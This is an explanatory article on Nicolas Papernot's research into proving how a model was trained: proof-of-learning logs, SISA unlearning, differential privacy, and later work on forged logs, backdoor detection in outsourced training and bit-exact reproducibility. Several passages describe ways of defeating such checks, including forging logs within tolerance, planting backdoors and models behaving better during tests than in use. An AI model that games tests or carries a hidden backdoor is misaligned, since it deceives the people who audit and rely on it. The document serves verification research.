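# Nicolas Papernot's research on proof-of-learning, machine unlearning and private training

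## Who Papernot is and what his group tries to prove about training

Nicolas Papernot is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who works on the security and privacy of machine learning. Much of his group's research is about what the developer of a finished model can prove to an outsider about how they trained it. The developer might claim that they trained the model themselves instead of copying somebody else's, that they removed a former customer's data, or that they protected the privacy of everyone in the dataset.

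These claims are about a model's past, and the finished model is a poor record of it. Anyone who receives the model, which is a file of numbers, can run it and measure its performance, but two developers could hand over identical files that they obtained in very different ways. So the party making the claim (the prover) has to supply evidence besides the model, and the party checking it (the verifier) needs a way to test that evidence without having to trust the prover.

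Papernot explained why he cares about this in a 2025 interview, Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. He compared the problem to the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which cars cut their emissions during the official test and raised them again afterwards. A dishonest AI company could similarly make its model behave better during a test than in ordinary use. A regulator may also punish an honest company over a good-faith claim that the regulator cannot confirm. Papernot found it unsatisfying simply to trust the developer. He also objected to leaving all the work to a public agency, which would need expertise in every field where people apply AI. He would rather have the developer issue cryptographic "certificates of good behavior" that a regulator can check easily.

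### Posts and affiliations

Papernot is an associate professor in electrical and computer engineering, computer science and law, according to his profile at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto where he is a faculty member. The website of his research group, the CleverHans Lab, gives the same rank and lists a chair at the French computing institute Inria that runs from 2025 to 2027. Some pages, including his CIFAR profile, still give his earlier rank of assistant professor. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, has funded him as a Canada CIFAR AI Chair since 2019.

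Papernot came to the subject by studying attacks on models. As a doctoral student at Pennsylvania State University, he worked on inputs that cause models to make mistakes, and CIFAR credits him and his collaborators with the first practical attacks on deep neural networks by an adversary without access to their internals. His group still focuses on how algorithms perform when someone malicious is involved, he told Brooks (2024) in *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program*, and its work on privacy led it to study how to remove data from trained models. For proofs about training, the potential adversary is often the model's developer.

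The appointment Brooks reported followed the Canadian government's creation of the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) in November 2024. The government awarded CIFAR $27 million to run an independent research programme alongside the institute, and its *Grants and Contributions* records list an AI safety agreement of the same value that runs to March 2029. Papernot co-directs the programme with Catherine Régis, a law professor at the University of Montréal. They provide scientific leadership and chair the council that sets priorities and decides on funding. CIFAR (2026) still named both as co-directors in February 2026.

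The programme is much broader than Papernot's own research. In 2025 it spent $2.4 million on 12 projects, including work on coordinated disinformation and the risks of companion chatbots (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). Eight more projects followed in March 2026 (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). One studies the economics of certifying AI systems for particular professional roles, which is fairly close to Papernot's concerns. Others deal with Indigenous data governance and political persuasion. The post gives Papernot a say in what Canada funds as AI safety, but it doesn't mean the Canadian government has adopted his methods.

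In 2023 Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, chose Papernot as an early-career fellow of its AI2050 programme and listed his project under "Geopolitics". The project aims at "verifiable AI treaties", under which countries would issue cryptographic certificates about their models and an international body would audit them. Schmidt Sciences' profile *Nicolas Papernot* describes such auditing as still out of reach at the scale that international regulation would need.

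The Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society lists Papernot as a faculty affiliate, a looser connection than his other posts. The institute is part of the University of Toronto and brings technical researchers together with lawyers, social scientists and philosophers. The main papers on proof-of-learning, unlearning and private training list his affiliations as the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, so they shouldn't be treated as Schwartz Reisman projects.

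Papernot's group and the Schwartz Reisman Institute do overlap, though, mostly through people. David Lie, a computer security researcher who co-wrote the group's *Machine Unlearning* paper, was one of the institute's first research leads in 2019 and became its director in July 2024, according to the institute's *David Lie appointed Director of SRI*. Mohammad Yaghini, a doctoral student of Papernot's who worked on proofs of learning, was also a graduate fellow there, according to the fellowship profile *Mohammad Yaghini*. Sheila McIlraith and Roger Grosse, who both have posts at the institute, co-wrote *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) with Papernot, on editing language models to remove the effect of chosen data.

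The clearest joint project, which Lie leads and Papernot takes part in, covers the whole AI pipeline. Canada's science research council and its signals intelligence agency are funding it with $5.6 million over four years. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI Director David Lie and collaborators awarded $5.6 million for cutting-edge research*, Lie said that it ranges from checking that nobody has tampered with the data to checking that training protects privacy. The institute has also published Papernot's writing on law, including *Why we should regulate information about persons, not "personal information"*, which criticises the basic category in Canadian privacy statutes.

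### Training in miniature

All three kinds of proof depend on how training works, and a model with a single parameter is enough to show it. Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days a patient will stay from the number of conditions the patient has. Its model is

predicted days = *w* × number of conditions

where *w* is the parameter, the number that training has to find. Large language models have billions of parameters or more, but developers set them by the same kind of procedure.

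The hospital has four records. Adams had one condition and stayed two days, Brown had two and stayed three, Chen had three and stayed five, and Smith had one and stayed three. Training starts from *w* = 0, which predicts a stay of zero days for everybody, and improves *w* by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step takes a small group of records, called a batch, and calculates the gradient for each record, which is the rate at which the error changes as *w* rises. The error is measured as half the squared difference between predicted and actual days, so the gradient for one patient is (predicted days − actual days) × number of conditions. The step then averages the gradients over the batch, multiplies the average by a small number called the learning rate (here 0.1), and subtracts the result from *w*.

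| Step | Batch | *w* before | Gradients | Average | *w* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adams, Brown | 0 | −2 and −6 | −4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | Chen, Smith | 0.4 | −11.4 and −2.6 | −7 | 1.1 |

After two steps, the training has used every record once. One such pass through the data is called an epoch. With more epochs, *w* would settle at about 1.76.

If the hospital saves the value of *w* during training, it has the checkpoints 0, 0.4 and 1.1. Someone who has the checkpoint 0.4, the records of Chen and Smith and the learning rate can redo the second step and check whether the result is 1.1, which is the idea behind proof-of-learning. If Smith later asks the hospital to delete Smith's record, the hospital can restart training from a checkpoint saved before that record was used, as in SISA training. The CleverHans Lab describes both methods in these terms.

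The order of the data also matters. With Chen and Smith in the first batch and Adams and Brown in the second, *w* goes to 0.9 and then to 1.075, so a verifier who knows the records but not their order cannot reproduce the run. Smith's record also affects later steps, and deleting it from the hospital's database does not undo this. If training had left out Smith's record, the second step would have used Chen alone and ended at 1.54. The next epoch would then have started from 1.54 instead of 1.1, which would have changed the gradients for Adams and Brown.

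Even if the hospital logs the starting value, the order of the batches, the learning rate and the seed of any random choices, a second run of the same code can still end with slightly different parameters. This happens because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding the 1 gives 1. A graphics processor splits a sum of thousands of terms among many parallel units, and the order in which their partial results arrive can vary from run to run. A different model of processor may also split the sum differently.

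Each discrepancy is tiny, but every later step builds on it, so the gap can grow over thousands of steps. Some software settings force a fixed order, but they tend to slow training and generally don't make two different kinds of processor produce the same results. A verifier who re-runs part of somebody's training therefore has to choose a tolerance, the largest mismatch they will accept, and a cheating prover will try to keep a forgery within it.

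### Differential privacy and zero-knowledge proofs

The published model could harm Smith by revealing private information. *Privacy and machine learning* (2018), a post on the CleverHans blog, describes a similar medical case in which a team releases a cancer-diagnosis model for doctors everywhere, and an attacker who inspects it learns that one named patient in the training data has heart disease. Ruling this out first requires defining what counts as protection. In *To guarantee privacy, focus on the algorithms, not the data*, Nikolov and Papernot (2021) asked for a criterion that captures what people mean by privacy and is precise enough to check.

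Differential privacy is the criterion that Papernot's group uses. Let *M* be a training algorithm that makes some random choices, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one record. *M* is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for every such pair and every set *A* of possible outputs

Pr[*M*(*D*) in *A*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) in *A*] + δ.

Since *D* and *D′* can swap places, the bound holds in both directions. One record therefore cannot make any outcome of training much more or less likely. If δ is zero, a probability can change by a factor of at most about 1.11 when ε = 0.1, 2.7 when ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 when ε = 8.

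When ε and δ are both 0, the two probabilities must be equal. Changing one record at a time can turn any dataset into any other of the same size, so the algorithm would produce the same distribution of models whatever the data. Privacy would be perfect, but the model would have learned nothing. Useful training needs ε above zero, and how far above is a matter of judgement.

The δ term is an allowance for failure and has to be very small. An algorithm that picked one of *n* patients at random and published their full record would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/*n*.

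The hospital's training fails the test. It makes no random choices, and after one epoch it gives *w* = 1.1 with Smith's record and *w* = 1.54 without it. If *A* is the set of all models with *w* below 1.2, the probability of landing in *A* is 1 with Smith's record and 0 without it, so the inequality holds only if δ is 1, which guarantees nothing. An attacker who knew the other three records could tell from *w* whether Smith was a patient. Private training methods make such differences harder to detect by adding random noise.

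Even when the guarantee holds, its meaning depends on what counts as a record. *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?*, a post that Papernot co-wrote, distinguishes protecting a single training example from protecting a user, who may have contributed many examples. Protecting a user is a stronger guarantee and can be harder to achieve. Differential privacy also doesn't prevent a model from learning facts about groups. In the Schmidt Sciences interview, Papernot gives the example of a model that predicts he likes cheese. He would object if the model had memorised his shopping history, but not if it made the prediction because French people in general like cheese, unless he wanted to keep the prediction itself private.

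It is also hard to verify that training met the definition. The definition covers the probabilities of outcomes across all the runs an algorithm might have made, but the verifier receives the result of only one run. A model with *w* = 1.3 could have come from a private algorithm or a non-private one. The evidence therefore has to concern the training process, which used the very records that the hospital must not show to outsiders.

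Cryptography offers a way around this with zero-knowledge proofs, in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else, such as the data or the model. If the statement is false, a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier.

Such a proof would let the hospital show that it had applied a specified private training algorithm to a particular set of records, without disclosing any of them. The hospital would first identify the records by publishing a commitment, a digital fingerprint that it could not later match to different data. Papernot says that nobody can falsify evidence of this kind, and he is right about the statement being proved. But the proof doesn't establish that the four records describe real patients, so a hospital that had invented Smith could produce an equally valid one. Proofs are also hard to compute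 for large models, because they have to cover an enormous amount of arithmetic. In a March 2025 talk at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *Verifiable Approaches to Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Papernot argued for designing learning algorithms and cryptographic protocols together.

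## Proof-of-learning: checking that a model was really trained

Someone who copies a trained model gets its parameters but not the history of its training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini, Papernot and colleagues, 2021) bases a test on this difference. It proposes that developers keep a log of their training and that a verifier re-run parts of it to settle any doubts.

Proof-of-learning has two intended uses. The first is settling ownership disputes, such as when a company finds a rival offering its model, both say they trained it, and a court has to decide. The second is checking outsourced training. A developer who pays others to do some of the computation wants to know that they did it properly. In this case, the hired worker is the prover and the developer is the verifier.

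Proof-of-learning resembles proof-of-work, which Bitcoin miners use to show that they have spent computing power. Miners solve puzzles that have no other use, whereas a proof-of-learning prover trains a model anyway and only has to keep records. Jia and colleagues wanted checking to take less computation than training, and faking a log to take at least as much. Checking can take less if the prover stores enough checkpoints, but the protocol has turned out not to ensure that forgery takes as much computation as training.

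### The log and the check

During training, the prover saves a checkpoint every *k* steps. For each step, the prover also records which examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples (a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters them) and settings such as the learning rate. With *k* = 1, the hospital's log would contain the checkpoints 0, 0.4 and 1.1, the two batches of patients, the hashes of their records and the learning rate of 0.1. Because such a log records which data went into each step, a developer might also offer it as evidence that they removed somebody's data.

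The prover then encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and timestamps it or publishes it on a public ledger. Encryption stops a thief from copying the log, and the timestamp stops the thief from claiming to have published it first. The prover can keep the training data private until a dispute arises. The hashes prevent the prover from then substituting other data to make a false log pass verification.

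The verifier first checks the starting parameters. Training usually starts from random numbers drawn from a standard distribution, so the verifier applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each layer of the network to assess whether its parameters plausibly came from that distribution. Without this check, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps, log those steps honestly, and pass off the owner's finished parameters as a lucky random start. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a model's parameters failed the test after an average of seven training steps, when its accuracy was 10.5%, compared with 10% for guessing.

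A prover who started from an existing model must also supply a proof for that model, and so on back to a randomly initialized model. Even an honest prover can fail if the chain is long. If each proof has a 99% chance of passing, a chain of ten passes only about 90% of the time.

Next, the verifier measures how far the parameters moved between neighbouring checkpoints and picks the *Q* largest moves in each epoch. For each move, it loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the *k* steps with the logged batches and settings, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. The proof fails if any mismatch exceeds the tolerance. In the hospital's single epoch, *w* moved by 0.4 and then by 0.7, so with *Q* = 1 the verifier would re-run only the second step.

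Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest updates because honest training tends to proceed in small ones, while a log assembled from unrelated pieces has a jump where they meet. When they joined two genuine logs, the jump was much larger than any real update. A verifier who checked one random step per epoch would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

### What checking costs

The CIFAR-10 experiment used ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 parameters. Training took 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps in all. The resource requirements below assume that the verifier checks one interval per epoch (*Q* = 1).

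| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints stored | Steps re-run | Share of training re-run | Share of images the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 390 | 200 | 78,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 39 | 2,000 | 7,800 | 10% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 78,000 | 200 | 0.3% | 40% |

Many developers already save a checkpoint every epoch, so the log in the top row needs hardly any extra space. But the verifier then has to repeat the entire training run. Repeating only 10% of it requires ten times as many checkpoints. These are easy to store for ResNet-20, at about a megabyte each. For a model with 8 billion parameters, at four bytes each, 2,000 checkpoints would fill 64 terabytes.

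The last column follows from a formula in the paper. If every image is equally likely to come up, the verifier needs a fraction 1 − (1 − *Qk*/390)^200 of the images. Each epoch shuffles the images into new batches, so re-running 10% of every epoch eventually exposes nearly the whole dataset. That would be a serious drawback for a hospital. Jia and colleagues suggested using a cryptographic protocol between the two parties to keep the data confidential, which would require more computation.

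### Why the verifier needs a tolerance

To find out how closely a re-run matches the original, Jia and colleagues repeated their own training with the same starting parameters, batches and settings. They measured the gap between the two sets of parameters in the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance, and divided it by the distance between two models they had trained independently, from different starting parameters and with different batches. The resulting error is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the re-run is no closer to the original than an unrelated model would be. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, they used the larger ResNet-50.

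| What they re-ran | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| The whole run | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| The whole run, with deterministic operations | 0.569 | 0.816 |

So a verifier who repeated an honest prover's whole run would end up with a model almost as different from the prover's as one trained separately by someone else, and comparing the two would not show whether the prover had really done the training. Single steps match very closely because each check starts from a logged checkpoint, so small discrepancies have no time to build up. Jia and colleagues also explained the divergence theoretically. If every step adds a little independent noise, the entropy of the run, a measure of uncertainty about its path, grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially.

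Deterministic operations, the software settings that force a fixed order of calculation, reduced the error on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100. They also slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than a percentage point.

The verifier therefore has to accept some mismatch. In their blog post about the work, *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) put the tolerance at about a hundredth of the distance between independent models, or five to ten times the error for single steps. But the error grows with the interval between checkpoints, so a prover who lengthens the interval to save storage needs a wider tolerance, which also helps forgers.

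### Can a forger do it for less?

A thief who has the final parameters, the training data and the settings, but not the log, could try to reconstruct the training backwards. This is easy for the hospital's model, because its second step turns any *w* into 0.5*w* + 0.9, so 1.1 must have come from 0.4. Nobody knows a formula for reversing a training step in a deep network, so the thief would have to search for the earlier parameters by trial and error, and testing one candidate takes about as much computation as a training step. Reversing 78,000 steps should therefore take at least as much computation as training for 78,000 steps.

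When Jia and colleagues reversed 50 training steps on CIFAR-10, the resulting log had an error of 0.048, compared with 0.001 for single steps of honest training. The parameters they reached generally failed the test for a random start.

This is a sensible argument, but Papernot and his colleagues could not prove it, so they presented it as a conjecture. The conjecture is also limited to forgers who work backwards by numerical search, whereas the protocol is secure only if every way of faking a log takes a lot of computation. Later work, including some by Papernot's own group, found that false proofs can pass the check and take less computation to produce than honest training.

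In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) concluded that nobody can design a provably robust check without a better understanding of optimisation in deep learning. Setting the best tolerance would require a precise account of how noise affects the course of training, and no such account exists. It is also unknown whether knowing the final parameters makes it easier to find a valid path to them.

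A log that passes verification is some evidence of training, but it doesn't prove that the prover did the computation. In an ownership dispute, the timestamp may matter more than re-running the training steps, because a thief's log will normally be later than the owner's if the owner registered one before the theft. But a regulator checking a developer's account of its own training has no rival log to compare it with. The protocol also doesn't cover imitation, since someone who trains a new model on an existing model's answers has really done that training and can log it honestly.

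### Incentives and second opinions

In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) settled for the weaker goal of making cheating unprofitable. Their scheme is meant for a blockchain whose participants earn rewards for training models. The system assigns the prover's random seeds, and the verifier re-runs randomly chosen stages of the training. Provers who skip more of the work save more but are more likely to lose their reward.

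The assigned seeds remove most of the need for a tolerance. Different machines still round differently, so Zhao and colleagues propose using high-precision arithmetic and a tolerance too small to help a cheater. The verifier's work also shrinks relative to training as the number of epochs *E* grows. The ratio is on the order of (log *E*)/*E*, or 1/*E* if participants put down a deposit about as large as the reward.

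All this assumes that dishonest provers want to save money. A prover who does the full training but inserts a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, has a different goal and may be willing to risk losing the reward. Zhao and colleagues' main guarantee doesn't cover such attackers, though they discuss extensions for them.

Papernot's group worked on the backdoor problem with researchers at the telecoms company Ericsson. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) considers a client who hires a cloud provider to train a model and has too little computing power to repeat any of the training. One provider does all the training in stretches, and the client has other providers repeat some stretches, chosen at random. Honest providers return similar models. A provider who is planting a backdoor has to teach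 the model a second task, which makes the model behave measurably differently. The client needs no preset tolerance because it can estimate normal variation from the honest results.

In a test with eight honest servers and eight malicious ones, each malicious server using its own backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of the malicious servers. It relies on the client knowing roughly what share of providers are honest, and on the dishonest ones not colluding or using the same backdoor. The guarantee is weak if an attacker needs to tamper with only one step. Sending a tenth of the training to two extra providers adds 20% to the computation but would catch such tampering only one time in ten. According to the paper, models tend to forget a backdoor unless the attacker keeps reinforcing it, so real attackers would probably have to risk detection more often.

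*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a system from the company Gensyn, needs only one honest provider. Two or more providers do the entire training, which at least doubles the computation. If their results differ, a referee compares hashes of their checkpoints to find the first step where they diverge, and then the first operation within that step. The referee re-runs only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. But two hashes match only if the numbers are identical to the last bit, so honest providers have to get exactly the same results even on different chips.

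### Getting the same numbers on every machine

Gensyn dealt with this by writing a software library, RepOps, that does its additions in the same order on every chip. In early tests it slowed the training of a billion-parameter model by about 60%. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) then used it in *OPEN-1B* to train a 1.6-billion-parameter language model. They also standardised the rounding rules, the random number generator and the order of the data. Anyone can now repeat any of the run's roughly 81,000 steps on a single consumer-grade machine and should get the same bits. The tolerance is zero, so a forger can't pass off a mismatch as numerical noise.

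The training cost about five times as much as a well-optimised conventional run on the same 48 processors. No single consumer machine could feasibly repeat the whole run, so Gensyn is relying on many volunteers to check a few steps each. Until they have checked every step, the remaining ones could contain poisoned data, and Donaghy and colleagues note that a few examples can be enough to create a backdoor. The audit also depends on Gensyn having published the entire dataset, which few commercial developers would do.

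Exact reproduction may be possible with less computation. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the chipmaker NVIDIA, makes the order of addition irrelevant instead of fixing it. The order matters only when a running total is rounded. The paper uses a 4-bit format whose numbers are so coarse that a 32-bit running total can usually hold their sum without rounding. The software confirms that no rounding occurs where it can, and otherwise calculates the sum exactly by a slower method.

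They trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA chips, and the results were identical bit for bit. On AMD chips, each step took 11.8% to 60.5% longer with larger inputs, and up to 77.3% longer with smaller ones, than in 4-bit training that doesn't guarantee identical results. Two hundred steps is a tiny part of a full training run, but the result suggests that a fivefold overhead may be avoidable.

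Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1 on "fully deterministic" infrastructure, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). This should help a company repeat its own run, but may not help a verifier with different chips. *Hawkeye* (2026) addresses this problem for an auditor who wants to repeat a graphics processor's calculations on an ordinary processor. *OVIG* (2026) still allows some mismatch, comparing gradients within a margin set by experiment, on the grounds that exact replay is hard to fit into optimised training.

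### Checking a sample of the steps

Even if every re-run matched perfectly, repeating all of them would take as much computation as training, so the verifier usually has to check a sample. If a share *s* of the log's segments is false and the verifier draws *n* segments at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is about 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. Five draws catch the forger 97% of the time when half the log is false, but only 5% of the time when 1% is false. Reaching 95% in the second case takes about 300 draws. Sampling is therefore likely to expose someone who skipped much of the training, but likely to miss a few altered steps.

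Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, used this kind of sampling to check scientists' training runs. The scientist has to commit to each epoch's checkpoints before anyone can know which segments the verifier will sample. The verifier also looks for unusual patterns in the gradients, but they could not distinguish a wholly fabricated run from an honest one with any of the statistical detectors they tried, so catching fabricated runs depended on re-running segments. The re-runs took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, but checking still took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as training, mainly because the verifier also trains a reference model. That is practical for the models they tested, which had at most 500,000 parameters, but not for a large language model.

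In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) moved the work of checking to the trainer. Their software records a compact fingerprint of the parameters at every step, replays about 1% of the steps during training, and produces a certificate that outsiders can check with little computation. For a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer than usual. In their tests, the software caught nearly all attempts to add, remove or replace as much training data as effective poisoning would require.

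The weak point is the software component that signs the records, which runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma's security proofs assume a cryptographically secure link to this component. For speed, their practical version uses a deliberately obscured program instead, and they assume that the trainer cannot forge its behaviour or alter it unnoticed. A trainer with full control of the machine would have many opportunities to try. Zero-knowledge proofs of training could remove this assumption, but they require far more computation.

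## Machine unlearning: removing data and showing that it was removed

Privacy laws in the European Union and California give people the right to have a company erase their personal data. Deleting Smith's record from the hospital's database doesn't undo its effect on the model, so the hospital would have to remove that effect too. This is called machine unlearning. The obvious way to do it is to replace the model with one trained without the record, but that is too expensive to do for every request.

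*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) sets out what a method needing less computation would have to achieve. It describes the EU's rule as a duty to take reasonable steps towards erasure, but sets a stricter standard. Training usually involves random choices, so the same data can lead to different models. Under this standard, called exact unlearning, the hospital has unlearned Smith's record if training on all four records and then removing Smith's gives exactly the same distribution of models as training on Adams, Brown and Chen alone. Approximate unlearning edits the trained model so that it resembles one trained without the data, which usually takes less computation but leaves some error.

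According to Bourtoule and colleagues, a hospital that trained with differential privacy would still need to unlearn Smith's record if it were withdrawn. They held that a withdrawn record should have no influence on the model, whereas differential privacy only limits each record's influence, unless ε is 0, in which case the model learns nothing. Exact unlearning removes the influence of only the withdrawn records, so the model can still learn from the rest.

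### SISA training

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA training, which limits how far each record's influence can spread. The developer splits the data at random into *S* shards and trains a separate model on each. These models exchange no information during training, so Smith's record can affect only one of them. The developer then divides each shard into *R* slices. Training starts on the first slice, continues on the first and second together, and so on until it covers the whole shard. The developer saves a checkpoint before adding each slice. To make a prediction, the developer runs all *S* models and takes a majority vote or averages their outputs.

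When Smith asks for deletion, the developer finds the shard and slice that contain the record, loads the checkpoint saved before that slice was used, and retrains that shard's model from there without the record. The other models never used the record, so they don't need retraining.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, retraining one shard's model is 20 times faster than retraining on everything. Slicing helps most if the record is in the last slice, because then the developer repeats only the last of 50 stages. If every stage has the same number of epochs, the last one accounts for 50/(1 + 2 + … + 50), or 1/25.5, of the shard's training. The best-case speed-up is therefore 20 × 25.5 = 510, or (*R* + 1)*S*/2 for *S* shards of *R* slices each.

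The average speed-up is much lower, because deleting a record from the first slice forces the developer to repeat the shard's entire training. Averaged over all the slices, the developer must repeat 2/3 + 1/(3*R*) of the shard's training, which is 67% here, so the expected speed-up is about 30. Adding more slices would hardly help, since slicing alone can never make the average deletion more than 1.5 times faster.

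Savings also shrink when the developer handles several requests together. Each request misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/*S*, so *K* requests require retraining on about 1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K* of the data. With 20 shards, that is 34% for 8 requests, 60% for 18 and 95% for 60, so sharding stops being useful at roughly 3*S* requests.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards and 50 slices. They measured retraining time by the number of training examples that had to be reprocessed, after checking that this number was proportional to actual training time. Their baseline was a developer who also waits for all the requests and then retrains once from scratch.

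| Dataset | Requests | Speed-up from sharding alone, by the formula | Reported speed-up, with slicing | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 3.0 | 4.63 | under 2 points |
| SVHN (photos of house numbers) | 18 | 1.7 | 2.45 | under 2 points |
| Mini-ImageNet (photos, 100 classes) | 4 | 5.4 | 8.01 | 16.7 points |
| ImageNet (photos, 1,000 classes) | 39 | 1.2 | 1.36 | 19.45 points |

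The ImageNet figure is for top-5 accuracy, the share of photos whose correct label is among the model's five best guesses. Saving about a quarter of the retraining is not nearly enough to justify losing almost 20 points. The loss is so large because each model is trained on too few examples of each class. With 20 shards, a model gets about 3,000 photos of each digit from SVHN, but only about 64 of each class from ImageNet.

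Transfer learning greatly reduces the accuracy lost to sharding. Bourtoule and colleagues started from a model already trained on ImageNet and used SISA only to adapt it to CIFAR-100. With ten shards, the loss was about 4 percentage points in top-1 accuracy and less than 1 point in top-5 accuracy. But this protects only the people whose data the developer uses to adapt the model. To remove a photo from the starting model's training data, the developer has to retrain that model and everything built on it.

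The 3*S* limit is more restrictive when more people ask for their data to be removed. Bourtoule and colleagues cite Google's experience with the right to be forgotten, which brought around one request per million records. At that rate, a dataset of a billion records would bring about 1,000 requests, and handling them together would save time only with more than about 330 shards. The developer would have to run that many models for every prediction.

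If the developer can predict who is likely to request deletion, it can put those people's data in a few small shards so that the others rarely need retraining. In a simulation with three countries whose residents made requests at different rates, this reduced retraining but lowered accuracy on SVHN from 95.7% to 94.4%. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that it could also make predictions less fair, since groups that a model treats badly may be the most likely to withdraw their data.

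Even exact unlearning doesn't always keep a deleted record private. *Forget Unlearning* points out that people may decide to withdraw after seeing what a published model does. If Brown withdraws because the model revealed something about Smith, Brown's absence from the next model is a clue about Smith, and retraining without either of them doesn't remove that clue. Methods that store partial computations to save time can also leak deleted information over a series of releases.

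### Why inspecting the model cannot prove removal

Bourtoule and colleagues assumed that the developer was honest. A dishonest developer has good reasons to keep the old model, since retraining costs money and may make the model worse. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) concluded that nobody could catch such a developer by examining the model.

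Their argument starts from the fact that a training step uses only the average gradient of its batch, and different records can have the same gradient. In the hospital's second step, when *w* was 0.4, Smith's record (one condition, three days) had a gradient of −2.6. The record of a patient with two conditions who stayed 2.1 days would have had the same gradient, so training would still have ended at *w* = 1.1 if the hospital had used that record instead. Someone who receives the finished model therefore can't tell which record the hospital used.

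This is a serious problem for any definition of unlearning based only on the parameters. If the test is whether training without Smith's record could have produced this model, the hospital may be able to pass without changing the model. Measuring how close an edited model is to a retrained one doesn't help either, because closeness doesn't establish that the record had no influence.

A proof-of-learning log has a similar weakness. A developer who refuses to unlearn can forge one more easily than a model thief can, because the developer already has a genuine training history and doesn't have to invent one. The developer needs to change only the steps that used Smith's record, replacing the record with other data that produce nearly the same update. The checkpoints stay the same, and the log passes if every mismatch is within the tolerance.

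Thudi and colleagues concluded that unlearning, like differential privacy, is a property of the algorithm, and that the only claim a developer can make that can be audited is that it ran a particular algorithm. They also said that their result invalidates all existing approximate methods, which seems too strong. The result rules out using similar parameters as proof of removal, but an approximate method can still have a guarantee about the distribution of models it produces. Thudi and colleagues accept that such guarantees are useful if someone verifies that the developer used the method.

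### Can the substitute match exactly?

The first major reply disputed whether substitute data can reproduce a training step exactly. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), by Teodora Baluta and four co-authors, gives conditions under which no other data could have produced exactly the same update at a particular checkpoint. A verifier can check these conditions efficiently, and they held at every checkpoint the paper sampled, including some that the earlier methodology had classed as forgeable. Thudi and colleagues had used a looser definition that allowed a small mismatch, but Baluta and her co-authors found that such a mismatch can lead to an observable difference in the final model. In a talk about the work, Baluta suggested that courts could use the test in lawsuits over copyrighted training data.

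Demanding an exact match is fair only if an honest developer can produce one. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, found that re-running a step on the same graphics processor with deterministic settings gave identical parameters. On a different processor, the parameters differed by a distance of up to about one millionth, so a verifier with zero tolerance would have rejected an honest log.

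They proposed setting the tolerance no higher than the rounding error that a verifier observes, which is tighter than Jia and colleagues had suggested for proof-of-learning. Existing forgeries usually fail this test by a wide margin. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the mismatch was at least 10,000 times the largest rounding error in standard 32-bit training, and about 100 times in bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format. But when the forger replaced only one example in a batch of 100 in bfloat16 training, the mismatch was sometimes no larger than rounding error. This exception matters because a deletion request often concerns one person's record. The record comes up again in every epoch, though, so the forger has to find a good enough substitute each time, and the quality of the substitutes varied greatly during training.

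Suliman and colleagues also noted that a mathematical solution may not be valid data. A record of a 2.1-day stay would look suspicious in a hospital that records whole days, and an image can't have a pixel brighter than the maximum. They conjectured that finding valid data that match exactly may be computationally infeasible even for simple models.

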